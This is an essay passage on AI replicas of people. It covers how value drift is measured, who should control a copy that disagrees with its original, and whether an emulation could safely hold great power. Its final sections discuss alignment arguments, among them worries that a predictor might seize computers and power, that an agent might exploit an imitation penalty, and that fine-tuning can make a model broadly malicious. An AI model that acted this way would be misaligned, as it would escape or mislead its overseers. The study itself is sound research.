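A survey can show which way a copy's values have moved, which an embedding distance can't. The tester places the copy on a fixed scale, lets it live or talk for a while, and then places it on the same scale again.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, looked for drift in about 1,200 AI characters based on real participants in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Each character had a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival and security to self-expression. Each character then took part in about six debates on topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers, carrying a summary of every debate into the next. An AI judge placed each character on both scales after its first two debates and again based on its whole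 history.

Under the stricter of two scoring rules, between 1.9% and 6.4% of characters drifted, depending on the model. But only 32% to 45% of characters had expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations, so the low drift rates do not show that the characters matched the people whose answers defined them.

The group's overall mix of values was also wrong. At the outset, 19.8% of characters were supposed to be moderate on both scales, but only 6.6% to 13.0% were at the end. The share who were both traditional and focused on survival grew from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. Since so few characters drifted, most of this distortion must have been present from the first conversations.

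In a smaller test, Atif and colleagues removed age, country, religion and other personal details, leaving only the assigned values. The share of GPT-4o characters that expressed those values rose from 44% to 71%, apparently because the model had been giving answers stereotypical of people with those details. Characters instructed to be persuasive were much more likely to depart from their values, apparently because of that instruction, which is worrying for anyone who wants a replica to argue on their behalf. The percentages are rough because they depend on an AI judge's reading of a conversation. A low drift score also doesn't show that a copy is faithful to the person unless someone compared the two at the start.

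### When a copy edits its own values

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 AI characters, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, in a simulated desert where they died if they ran out of water. Each character had a permanent profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and an editable copy of that profile. Each rated the importance of its new memories, and when its ratings added up to more than a set threshold, the model reread both profiles and either revised the copy or left it unchanged. The software was meant to save every profile at fixed intervals, so that the researchers would have records of the characters that never revised their profiles as well as those that did.

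Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 boundaries such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy," concerned self-deception. In a separate test, five of the 25 characters revised their profiles at the lowest threshold and one did at the highest. How often a copy reconsiders its values therefore depends partly on the threshold its operator chooses.

Counting edits can exaggerate moral change. In one run the ruthless characters had a net gain of nine boundaries, but a net gain of only one that protected anyone else. The experiment also cannot show why the characters changed. All of them ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training to be helpful and honest may have influenced the changes, and a prompt that displays an old and a new profile side by side may suggest that some change is expected. Ng and colleagues add that an edited self-description does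 not prove that values or conduct have changed.

Edits to the copy's file are the easiest kind of drift to detect, because the operator can keep the first version where the copy cannot alter it and record every later one. Deciding which edits are justified is harder. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) attributes part of the problem to systems that make lasting changes on thin evidence. If a woman tells her replica after a bad day that she hates her job, the replica probably should not record this as a settled belief, but it probably should if she repeats it for six months.

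### When the underlying model changes

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, propose testing whether an agent remains the same after moving to another model. The tester runs the agent twice on the old model to measure how much its behaviour ordinarily varies, then loads the same description, memories and rules into the new model. A difference in behaviour between the old and new models counts as drift only if it is larger than the ordinary variation.

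One study ran this test 5,760 times with three models and an office assistant whose file described it as strict about rules. Before each scenario, the assistant was asked how it would handle pressure to break a policy, and on every model it said it would follow the rules. When the pressure came, the models behaved differently. Moving the assistant from one model to another sometimes caused significant drift and sometimes none that the test could detect. The assistant's description and memories made one model much more compliant but had almost no effect on the other two. Asking a replica after an upgrade whether it still holds its old values is therefore a poor test. Its operator should give it the same decisions to make before and after the upgrade.

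The operator may not know that the model has been upgraded. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 a provider retired one model and began sending requests for it to a successor, with no change visible to callers. It recommends recording which model actually served each round.

Further training can also change more about a copy than its makers intend. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a well-known experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and found that it became malicious on unrelated subjects too. A broad shift in character was apparently an efficient way for the model to fit the examples. A company that trained a woman's replica to sell insurance might likewise change how it talked to her children.

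### Reading the model's internal activity

While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some directions in these numbers correspond to character traits, so they can look for drift inside the model as well as in its words.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to make a persona vector from a description of a trait, such as generosity. The model answers the same questions under prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it. The researcher averages the activations in each group and subtracts the suppressed average from the other. The result, *v*, points from less generous to more generous. Later, the researcher can calculate a generosity score, *a · v*, by multiplying the current activations, *a*, by *v* number by number and adding up the products. *Persona Vectors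 in Games* (2026) uses this calculation on models playing economic games. If a replica's generosity score falls month after month on the same questions, the replica may be drifting even if its answers still sound right.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for the roles from those for the model's normal assistant character, which gave an axis with the assistant at one end. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while talk with emotionally distressed users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well. Limiting how far the activations could move from the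 assistant end cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable.

This safeguard could itself cause a replica to drift. A faithful replica of a sarcastic, bitter man should differ noticeably from the assistant, and when replicas drift, they may well drift towards it, as Paul did. A vector made for the man himself would measure the replica's drift better. A researcher could make one by subtracting the model's activations when it plays similar men from its activations when it plays him. The vector would capture only the differences that appeared in response to the questions used to make it, and the researcher would have to make a new one for each new model.

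These readings also require access to the model's internals, which *Nautilus Compass* (2026) notes is unavailable to people who use Claude, GPT or Gemini through a company's service. They would have to rely on the company to take the readings, or on tests of what the replica writes and does.

### Judges who know the person

A husband may notice that something is wrong with his wife's replica long before a questionnaire does. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a way to score such judgments. A judge sees pairs of replies, one from the original and one from the copy, and picks out the original's. If *a* is the share of pairs the judge gets right, the copy's indiscernibility is:

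*I* = 1 − |2*a* − 1|

*I* is 1 when a judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0 when a judge is always right. A judge who is right 70% of the time gives 1 − |2 × 0.7 − 1| = 0.6. A judge who is right 30% of the time also gives 0.6, because someone who is wrong that consistently can tell the two apart but has mislabelled them.

The test needs many pairs. With only ten, a judge guessing at random usually won't get exactly five right, and the average score will be about 0.75 even if the copy is perfect.

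The score also depends on who is judging and for how long. A stranger with five minutes can check little beyond manner and style, whereas a spouse knows how the person has changed over the years. Brunet cites a study of 248 people caring for relatives with degenerative brain diseases. Loss of moral character contributed more than memory loss to their feeling that the patient was no longer the same person. A husband might therefore notice that a replica has become less kind before noticing that it has forgotten a holiday, though nobody has tested this.

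To detect drift, the same judges would have to repeat the test over months. As of July 2026, Brunet knew of no published study in which anyone had done this with a copy. A lower score might not mean that the copy had drifted, because the wife may have changed instead.

### The baseline problem

Any measure of drift must compare the copy with a baseline, such as the original when the copy was made or the original now.

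Suppose a woman answered 100 yes-or-no questions in 2021, when a company made two copies of her. One is frozen, and the other learns from what happens to it. In 2026 all three answer the questions again. She has changed 30 of her answers. The frozen copy has changed five, including two that she also changed. The learning copy has changed 30, including 15 that she also changed.

| Answers that agree, out of 100 | Frozen copy | Learning copy |
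|---|---|---|
| Original in 2021 and original in 2026 | 70 | 70 |
| Copy in 2026 and original in 2021 | 95 | 70 |
| Copy in 2026 and original in 2026 | 69 | 70 |

The frozen copy matches the woman's 2021 answers very closely, while the learning copy has drifted far from them. The two copies match her 2026 answers about equally well. Neither comparison shows whether the learning copy changed for reasons that would have persuaded her. Some of her 30 changed answers may not reflect real changes of mind, since people often answer the same question differently after two weeks, so the company should ask her the questions twice in 2026.

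Brunet argues that over long periods a copy should not have to match either version of the woman it was made from, because she and the copy have had different experiences and she too would have turned out differently if other things had happened to her. On this view, the best copy diverges from her "as the original would have diverged from itself". Brunet compares this to forecasting, where the climate is predictable even though nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year. In this comparison, a person's climate is the probability of each response given her history and the situation.

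For example, the woman of 2021 might lend money to relatives eight times out of ten, but only one time in ten after somebody had failed to repay her. By 2026 her brother has cheated her and she refuses everyone. The learning copy still lends because nobody has cheated it. The two now behave in opposite ways, though they would respond alike to the same experiences. The company could check this by restarting the copy from its 2021 state, taking it through the main events of her five years, and asking the 100 questions again. If the copy now gave her new answer on 24 of the 30 questions where they had differed, and kept most of its other 70 answers, their different experiences would explain most of the earlier mismatch.

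The original has lived only one life, so nobody can observe the range of people she might have become. Researchers could partly get around this by testing many people at once. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that long-running panel surveys question the same people for years and record events in their lives. Researchers could build replicas from people's early answers, give them the events that followed, and see how well they predict the later answers. Giving a replica only the date is unlikely to be enough. When Zhang and Ma did this, their replicas registered the date but gave it little weight.

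I think Brunet's standard is right for a copy that leads a life of its own, but not for one that speaks for a living person. If the woman now refuses to lend money, a replica that agrees to a loan in her name has misrepresented her, even if it came to differ from her naturally. The standard could also excuse almost any change. If a company's replica began recommending the company's own products, the company could say that she would have come to like them too. To prevent this, the company would have to state in advance how it expects the copy to change and what would count as failure.

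### What remains testable when the original is dead

Once the original has died, nobody can compare the copy with the original now. Several other tests are still possible:

- The operator can compare the copy with its own first answers, profile and activations, provided that somebody saved them.
- Its makers can hold back some letters or recordings when they build the copy and check later whether it still predicts what the person said in them.
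- Family and friends can judge it against their memories, though these fade, and years of talking to the copy may alter them.
- Researchers can test the same method on living people, to learn how quickly copies of that kind usually go wrong.

All of these methods compare the copy with the person as she was, or estimate how reliable such copies are in general, so they can't show what she would have thought of a grandchild's marriage that took place ten years after her death.

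Brunet suggests a further test that does not need the original. People grow cautious after losses and feel bound by their promises because they cannot undo what has happened to them. A copy that knows its operator can reset it may not develop this way, and a judge who had never met the person might notice over months. Brunet presents this as a conjecture. To test it, researchers would separately vary whether a copy believes it can be reset and whether its operator does reset it.

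### Emulations that run faster than real time

An emulation on a fast enough computer could run at 100 times normal speed. If the woman's husband visited once a month to check on it, it would live through more than eight years between visits. The operator would therefore have to schedule checks by the emulation's own clock and slow it down whenever a human judge wanted to talk to it.

If the scan were harmless, the woman would still be alive to compare with the emulation, but she would be only five weeks older when it had lived through ten years. Nobody could measure how much she changes in ten years until long after that. Brunet warns against treating calendar time and the number of conversations as the same thing, because ten conversations over six months and ten thousand in a week test different qualities. A fast emulation would have many experiences while little happened in the outside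 world, and most of them would come from its own thoughts or from other fast minds. No human has lived through ten years like that, so there would be little evidence of how the woman would have changed in its place.

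## Whose values govern when the copy and the original disagree

Measuring how far a copy differs from its original does not settle which of them should prevail. Suppose a company copies a woman called Ruth when she is 40, and she gives the copy control of a $10 million charitable fund. She opposes experiments on animals, so the fund pays for campaigns to end them. When she is 52, a drug developed using mice saves her son from dying of leukaemia. At 55, she wants the fund to pay for leukaemia research, including research on mice. The copy still has the values she had at 40 and would keep funding the campaigns.

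The founder of a charitable trust usually cannot change its purpose unless she kept the power to do so, and that rule might settle this case without any philosophy. Suppose instead that whoever controls Ruth's fund may change its purpose, and that nobody wrote down what should happen if she and the copy disagreed.

The governing values could be those Ruth held at 40, those she holds now, those the copy holds now, or those Ruth would hold if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. No simple rule for choosing among them works well in every case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight goals that an AI system could pursue for someone whose preferences change, such as satisfying her initial or final preferences. Each goal either gives the system a reason to influence her in ways she might not want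 or makes it so cautious that it would often do nothing.

### Ruth's values at 40

The best-known argument for letting an earlier self prevail comes from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, she should think of the man who remains as only his later self. In middle age he grows cynical and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

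A person of sound mind can normally release others from promises made to him. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one cannot release her from it. Parfit holds that psychological connections come in degrees, so if a man's character changes enough, it may be more accurate to describe him as two successive selves.

If Ruth, at 40, had told the copy to ignore her if she ever abandoned the animals, the copy would be in the wife's position. Such commitments can be valuable, because campaigners who hire staff and plan ten years ahead need to know that their funding will not depend on the founder's latest opinion. But Ruth never asked the copy to resist her, and giving it a job did not imply that request.

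This candidate does worst when a person's early ideals were terrible. If Ruth had belonged to a racist movement at 40, she might have thought its ideals essential to her too. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers a theory on which people should choose the plan they now think best and follow it to the letter. He objects that it seems to forbid acting on new preferences, and asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have such a tight grip. Whether self-binding respects autonomy also depends on who has the autonomy. If it belongs to Ruth across her whole life, she may be directing her own life, but if each successive self has it, Ruth at 40 is taking choices away from Ruth at 55.

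In Parfit's story, the young Russian is gone and his wife can only remember what he wanted, but Ruth's copy can still argue for what she believed at 40. If the copy is a conscious emulation, it may be more strongly connected to the 40-year-old Ruth than Ruth is now, and so have a better claim to hold others to the promises they made to her at that age. That does not show that Ruth has lost her own claim to the fund.

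### Binding yourself in advance

Some psychiatric patients sign a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract. While well, a person with bipolar disorder, for example, agrees to treatment that she expects to refuse during a future episode. The name comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without sailing to his death, and told them not to untie him however much he begged. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a representative of the treatment team signs too, and the patient cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

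In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed explanations from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder. Of the respondents, 82% supported self-binding directives, and most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. Another 12% rejected the directives, and two-fifths of that group said their thinking when unwell was valid. Fewer than 6% of the people invited completed the survey, so these figures may not represent patients in general.

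A Ulysses contract is easiest to justify when it guards against a temporary change, because the patient can say after she recovers whether she is glad that doctors overruled her. Pettigrew draws a similar contrast between temptation and experiences that transform a person. Someone who spends half an hour on social media wishes afterwards that he had stopped after five minutes, whereas someone who becomes a parent may never again want his old life. Ruth is not ill, and she will probably not return to the values she had at 40.

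Ruth could still have bound herself to a limited extent by requiring the copy to wait 60 days before carrying out any change of purpose, and longer if doctors doubted her capacity or a new friend stood to gain. Someone other than the copy would have to decide whether these conditions held, because the copy could otherwise keep the money by declaring her unfit. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* warns that these contracts usually take effect when the patient is probably still legally competent.

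### Ruth's values at 55

Ruth is alive and of sound mind, and the copy has only the authority over the fund that she gave it. Fenwick and Jurcys hold that a digital twin is an extension of the person, who should keep the ultimate rights over its use, transfer and deletion. Since she was 40, Ruth has also learned from sitting beside a child who needed the drug, an experience the copy lacks.

Ruth's present values have a weaker claim if someone manipulated her into them. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100, so the total after three is +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step therefore has an incentive to convert him, and the converted Bob will approve. A drug company that changed Ruth's mind with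 a personalised campaign might win her sincere approval in the same way.

Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with how someone influenced them is a poor safeguard. Pettigrew discusses an example in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push somebody into adopting a child. The new parent comes to love the child and, on learning about the methods, is glad that the government used them.

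The cause of a change in values matters, but it can be hard to find. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time. Some also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Their choices alone could not show whether they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them.

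Ruth should therefore give reasons along with her instructions. If she says that her son's illness made her see what patients lose when research stops, she has changed her mind in an ordinary way, and anyone who thinks she has been manipulated should have to show how.

### If Ruth develops dementia

The debate about dementia is over whether a person's earlier self may overrule a later self who cannot defend her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who prizes her intellect and states in writing that she does not want her life prolonged if she gets Alzheimer's disease. She gets it, stops caring about her intellect, and enjoys gardening and music. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which doctors could easily cure.

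The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow her directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he distinguished between viewing such a patient as she is now and viewing her in light of her whole life. He later separated experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which concern whether what a person cares about turns out well. Preserving a sailor's beloved boat can serve his critical interests even after he has died. On this account, the woman still has an interest in not ending her life with dementia, although she no longer remembers it. That interest outweighs her present enjoyment because she formed it when she could still act on her own convictions.

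The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. People who write directives are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and following their instructions may harm or discriminate against the person who is living it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that a patient who can no longer plan may still value things, such as her family, and that these values should then guide her care.

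Neither Dworkin's argument nor Dresser's favours the copy over Ruth at 55. Dworkin lets the earlier self govern only when the later one has lost the capacity for autonomy, which Ruth still has. If she developed dementia at 70, his argument would favour the values she held when she was last competent, and would therefore support the leukaemia research. The copy would be a misleading guide to those values because it dates from before she changed her mind.

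Dresser's objections are also weaker against a directive about money than against one about treating pneumonia, since Ruth might never notice what the fund paid for. They would regain their force if the fund also paid for her care.

The comparison with dementia fails because Ruth and her copy can discuss their disagreement, while no one can reason with a directive. She could show the copy her son's medical records and ask whether it would still refuse to pay for the research. If it changed its answer, the dispute would be over; otherwise, it might give her a good argument that she had forgotten. They could also compromise by dividing the fund's money between two causes, whereas a patient with pneumonia either gets treatment or doesn't. But winning the argument should not settle the matter, because a copy that never tires might simply be better at arguing.

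### The copy's own values

If the copy is a conscious emulation, it has spent fifteen years running the fund and has made promises to campaigners. The philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who see an advance directive as a decision, argue that if illness turned someone into a different individual who was still a person, the earlier one would have no right to run the later one's affairs. By the same reasoning, Ruth has no right to rewrite an emulation's convictions because she regrets having shared them.

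That gives the emulation a right to its own mind, but no right to Ruth's money. A human trustee who disagreed with the founder could argue with her or resign, and losing the post would not be like dying. Ruth could therefore have the final say over the fund without the right to retrain or delete the emulation.

Letting the copy's current values govern would be most dangerous if those values had changed. In this case they match Ruth's at 40, but a copy that learned from experience, or that its operator had modified, might start funding the company that runs it, which Ruth would not have wanted at any age. If the copy were an unconscious replica, nobody would hold the values that controlled the money.

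### The values she would reach by reflection

At 40 Ruth had never seen a child nearly die, and at 55 she may be giving her own son's disease too much weight. One could ask what she would want if she knew everything she and the copy know and had plenty of time to think. This standard could correct mistakes from both ages, and Ruth presumably wants to do the right thing with the money more than she wants to win the argument.

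Nobody can observe this ideally informed Ruth. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a version that is easier to test: a course of action has "reflective endorsement" to the extent that the person still supports it when she looks back from a chosen later date. But the answer can depend on the date, since Ruth would have endorsed the campaigns at 45 and would reject them at 55. Asking which preferences she would prefer to have does not help much either because, as Pettigrew notes, those second-order preferences often change along with the others.

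Pettigrew himself proposes that each self should decide by a weighted average of what all the person's selves value, including past and future ones. Suppose Ruth at 40 scores the campaigns 10 out of 10 and the research 2, while Ruth at 55 scores them 4 and 9. With equal weights, the campaigns win 7 to 5.5. If Ruth at 55, her present self, gets three-quarters of the weight, the research wins 7.25 to 5.5. The result depends on the weights, and people will disagree about those for the same reasons they disagreed about the fund. The method also assumes that a score of 10 means the same at both ages.

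In the worst case, someone else claims to know what Ruth would think on reflection. The company running the copy could say that she and the copy are both mistaken and that a wiser Ruth would choose a third cause. It is safer for Ruth to reflect for herself, by waiting and hearing the copy's arguments before she decides. The decision should then be hers while she is alive and competent, unless she clearly bound herself in advance.

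### Arrangements for control

Ruth could have avoided most of this trouble by deciding at 40 who would control the copy. The table compares five arrangements and shows which views of what a copy is are compatible with each. It assumes that the copy is an unconscious replica, except under views that treat it as a person. Under those views, nobody could retrain or delete the copy without its consent.

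| Arrangement | Who can pause it | Who can retrain it | Who can delete it | Views that could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The operator, to repair faults | Nobody | Nobody while the fund lasts | Product; representative, if Ruth chose to bind herself |
| Regular updating | Ruth | Ruth, through the operator | Ruth | Representative, product, extension |
| Authority that expires | Ruth; it also stops if she does not renew it | Ruth, at each renewal | Ruth, when a term ends | New person, representative, product |
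| Veto for the original | Ruth, by blocking payments | The operator, unless Ruth objects | The operator, unless Ruth objects | New person; same person, if the copy has a veto too |
| Independent guardian | The guardian | The guardian, after hearing both sides | The guardian, with Ruth's consent | Same person, new person, product; representative, if Ruth loses capacity |

If the copy is the same person as the original, Ruth and her emulation have equal claims to speak for the woman Ruth was at 40, so neither should control the other. The view that a tool can be part of someone's mind applies only if the copy is regularly updated to match Ruth's current values, because a tool that opposes her is hardly part of her mind.

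A frozen copy would still be funding the campaigns when Ruth was 80, and could continue after her death. Freezing would protect the fund if somebody manipulated her, but it would also prevent changes made for good reasons. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind simulated people whose AI assistants pulled them towards their own past values while society changed around them. The stronger the pull, the worse the simulated people did. But success in the simulation meant keeping up with society, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to old values could protect people if, for example, support for human rights collapsed.

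Their rule for updating an assistant could also apply to Ruth's copy:

new record = (1 − λ) × old record + λ × Ruth's current values

With λ = 0 the copy's values never change, and with λ = 1 it adopts her latest values at every update. If λ is 0.2 and the operator updates the copy once a year, three updates after her son's illness would move it 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the way to her new position. It might then fund mouse research for some diseases but not others, which Ruth has never wanted. More frequent updates would fix the delay, but the copy would then follow her just as quickly if somebody deceived her. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap", in which people rely on an assistant that agrees with them, so it gains more influence over them, and neither detects when both are going wrong.

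If the copy's authority had expired every five years, Ruth would have renewed it at 45 and 50 and refused at 55. Unless she had paused the copy, it would have had three more years to spend money on a cause she no longer supported. If she were in a coma when a term ended, the fund would stop making grants until someone with authority took over. This would inconvenience the campaigners, but it is safer than letting an old copy continue indefinitely. A conscious copy would lose its job when its authority expired, but it would continue to exist.

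A veto would let Ruth block every payment to the campaigns but not make the copy fund the research, so the $10 million might go unspent. The veto would also do little good unless she could see what the copy was doing. The *AI Governance Product Roadmap* of NEAR, a blockchain project, describes planned AI delegates that would vote on people's behalf. Users could monitor a delegate's votes and reasoning and rate how well it represents them. Even with such records, a fast copy could send Ruth more proposals than she had time to read.

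An independent guardian, such as a retired judge, could hear both sides and investigate whether anyone had manipulated Ruth. The nobleman's wife had a similar power, but she could hardly be neutral because she had loved the young man. A guardian with no stake in the fund would still have opinions about animals and medicine, and might present them as what Ruth really wanted. So the guardian should have to publish reasons and should not be able to choose a new cause.

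Ruth would do best to combine authority that expires with a guardian who steps in only if she loses capacity or there is good evidence of manipulation. If she wanted to bind herself as the Russian did, she could do so in writing, for part of the money and a fixed number of years. An emulation that lost control of the fund would keep its mind and its backups. Schwitzgebel argues in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* that destroying an AI person's backup wrongs her even if she never needs it. The emulation could also keep campaigning against animal experiments with money it raised itself.

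## Whether an uploaded person could be trusted with great power

Ruth could take the fund away from her copy because banks and courts would follow her instructions. She would have no such advantage over an emulation that thought faster than she did, ran as a thousand copies and controlled more money than most governments. Yet some researchers hope to make powerful AI safe by copying a person. They reason that a faster version of a decent person should also be decent, so nobody would have to work out how to give a machine human values.

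### The case for copying a person

The alignment researcher Cole Wyeth defends this hope in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). Someone could in principle scan a woman's brain and run the emulation at high speed, which would produce an agent more capable than she is that wants nearly what she wants. For Wyeth, this shows that a stronger mind can be aligned with a weaker one, and he suspects that there is essentially no other way to achieve it. He makes four claims:

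| Claim | Meaning | Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident that it is true |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original | Roughly true of some people but not others |
| Weak upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless it contains an emulation of her | Knows of no other convincing plan |
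| Strong upload necessity | A perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation | A very strong claim, but reasonably plausible |

Only the first two claims bear on whether to trust an upload. The other two are about whether anything else would work.

Weak sufficiency is plausible but guarantees little. Wyeth imagines an emulation that ends up ruling the world, and expects it to protect its original and try to improve her life. It could do that for Ruth yet care about nobody else, or ignore everything she wanted done with the world.

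Strong sufficiency would give Ruth much more, because the emulation would act on the wishes she had before the upload, even if they concerned only her own welfare. Wyeth thinks some people are sentimental enough that their uploads would serve them in almost any circumstances, though torture could turn nearly any upload against its original. But he concedes that a single upload would become less like its original over time and would have to keep studying her just to know what she wanted. He suspects that in most cases strong sufficiency would eventually become weak sufficiency, or something worse.

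### Values that refer to oneself

Many of people's desires are about themselves. Wyeth wants to spend ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, which is different from wanting somebody to solve them. If Ruth wants to be the one who looks after her son, her emulation will want to be the one too. Their shared desire puts them in conflict, because only one of them can have the spare room next to his.

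Wyeth hopes an emulation's values could be "re-centred", so that both it and its original would be satisfied with the emulation's achievements. He admits this may fail for people whose values are strongly tied to being one particular person in one place.

Such values make his other two claims more plausible. An AI that served Ruth fully would have to understand what she means by "my work" or "my family", and Wyeth thinks this may take a model about as complex as her mind. He considers cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants by watching and working with them, and treats their wishes as its own goal. He expects that if this method succeeded, the AI's model of the person would become detailed enough to be, in effect, an emulation.

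One reader of the post objected that any capable AI dealing with a person would build an accurate model of her, whether or not it was on her side. Wyeth replied that an aligned AI would also make that model central to its decisions. This is a real difference, but it does not show that the model must be a whole mind. A lawyer can serve a client well while knowing only a small part of what the client thinks. Wyeth knows of no airtight argument for or against his position.

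### Learning a person by imitation

Nobody can scan a human brain in enough detail yet, so Wyeth proposes training a program to imitate a person. The program would act on its best guess about her interests while it kept learning, like a partial upload whose goal is to be completed. Until it was complete, it would have to accept correction, because it might harm her before it understood her. Unlike a destructive scan, this method would leave the original person alive.

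The main technical objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compares such a program to an alien actress. To predict exactly what a human would do, the actress must understand humans very well, but she does not have to be human.

The comparison relies on a difference between behaving like someone and predicting her. Suppose Ruth would lend money to a cousin 30% of the time. A simulation of Ruth only has to answer yes or no once, but a predictor has to estimate the 30%, because its trainers score it on the probability it gave to what she actually did. Even an estimate based on 100 runs of the simulation would typically be off by about four percentage points. Estimating probabilities this way quickly gets harder for sequences of choices, since 20 yes-or-no decisions have more than a million possible outcomes. Training may therefore favour a cleverer method than simulating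 Ruth. The program could then contain something more capable than she is, which works out what she would do but might behave quite differently in a situation unlike its training.

Wyeth accepts this argument, though he thinks it unclear whether the inner predictor would have any long-term aims beyond predicting. He proposes making prediction easier. If the program's data fully determined Ruth's next action, one run of a simulation would be enough to predict it, and the actress would have no advantage. He would therefore give the program recordings of her brain and body. Fresh recordings might let it read off a decision she had already made, so the trainers would supply older and older ones as training went on. He would also start from an untrained network instead of fine-tuning a large language model, so that a failed copy would probably not begin much smarter than a human.

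That advice rules out the way people make replicas today, by prompting or fine-tuning a general model. The plan also needs far better brain recordings than anyone can make. In a later note, Wyeth wrote that the biggest obstacle was keeping the program from having to predict the world around the person as well as the person. If Ruth's next remark depends on a phone call, the program has to model the caller too. Avoiding this would require a very carefully controlled training environment, and he does not know how hard that would be to build.

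### Whether a good imitator would be safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that did both would be imitating humans very badly, and an advanced imitator should do it well.

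Yudkowsky argued earlier that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, so some part of it may aim to predict accurately, and that part could seize computers and power to do its job better. Cohen and Hutter reply that that part's choices would never have had a visible effect outside the computation that produces the prediction. The simplest theory consistent with its experience is that they have no outside effect, so it would have no reason to try to affect the outside world.

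The weakness in their main argument is that no human has ever had total control, so we have no record of what one would do with it. Imitating humans also doesn't keep an AI at human level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train AI on the writing of almost everyone rather than one person, and that an AI can add fast search, software tools and copies of itself.

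Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, 2021) designed an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Suppose it is imitating Ruth and has two theories about her. In one, she lends 70% of the time and refuses 30%. In the other, she does each half the time. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it lends 50% of the time, refuses 30%, and asks Ruth the remaining 20%. It asks less often as it learns which theory is right. Cohen and his colleagues proved that if an event would be unlikely with Ruth making every decision, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in her place.

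*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. Developers often reward an AI for doing a task well but penalise it for straying from what a trusted human would probably do. The paper shows that this can fail when the AI has only a prediction of the human's behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor gives some probability to the human doing something strange, so the AI can do it with little penalty. The proof concerns an idealised predictor that nobody could build. A cautious imitator like the one from 2021 would solve the problem in theory, but the paper describes how to approximate one in practice as an open question. The guarantee also covers only what the human would not do, so if Ruth would abuse great power, a perfect imitator of her might too.

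Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that imitation can capture how a person learns. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he accepts that a language model can imitate "Joe today", and even Joe after a month of studying some mathematics. But if Joe spent years building a new science, his brain would keep changing, and each new idea would depend on earlier changes. A model whose internal numbers are fixed would have to reproduce all those changes in its temporary activity. Some readers replied that a model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that notes do little to help a reader who has not yet learned the concepts in them.

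Developers could add a separate learning system to the imitator. The copy would then change through both Ruth's way of learning and the added system, so its good behaviour on the first day would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in its tenth year.

### Why a faithful copy could still be dangerous

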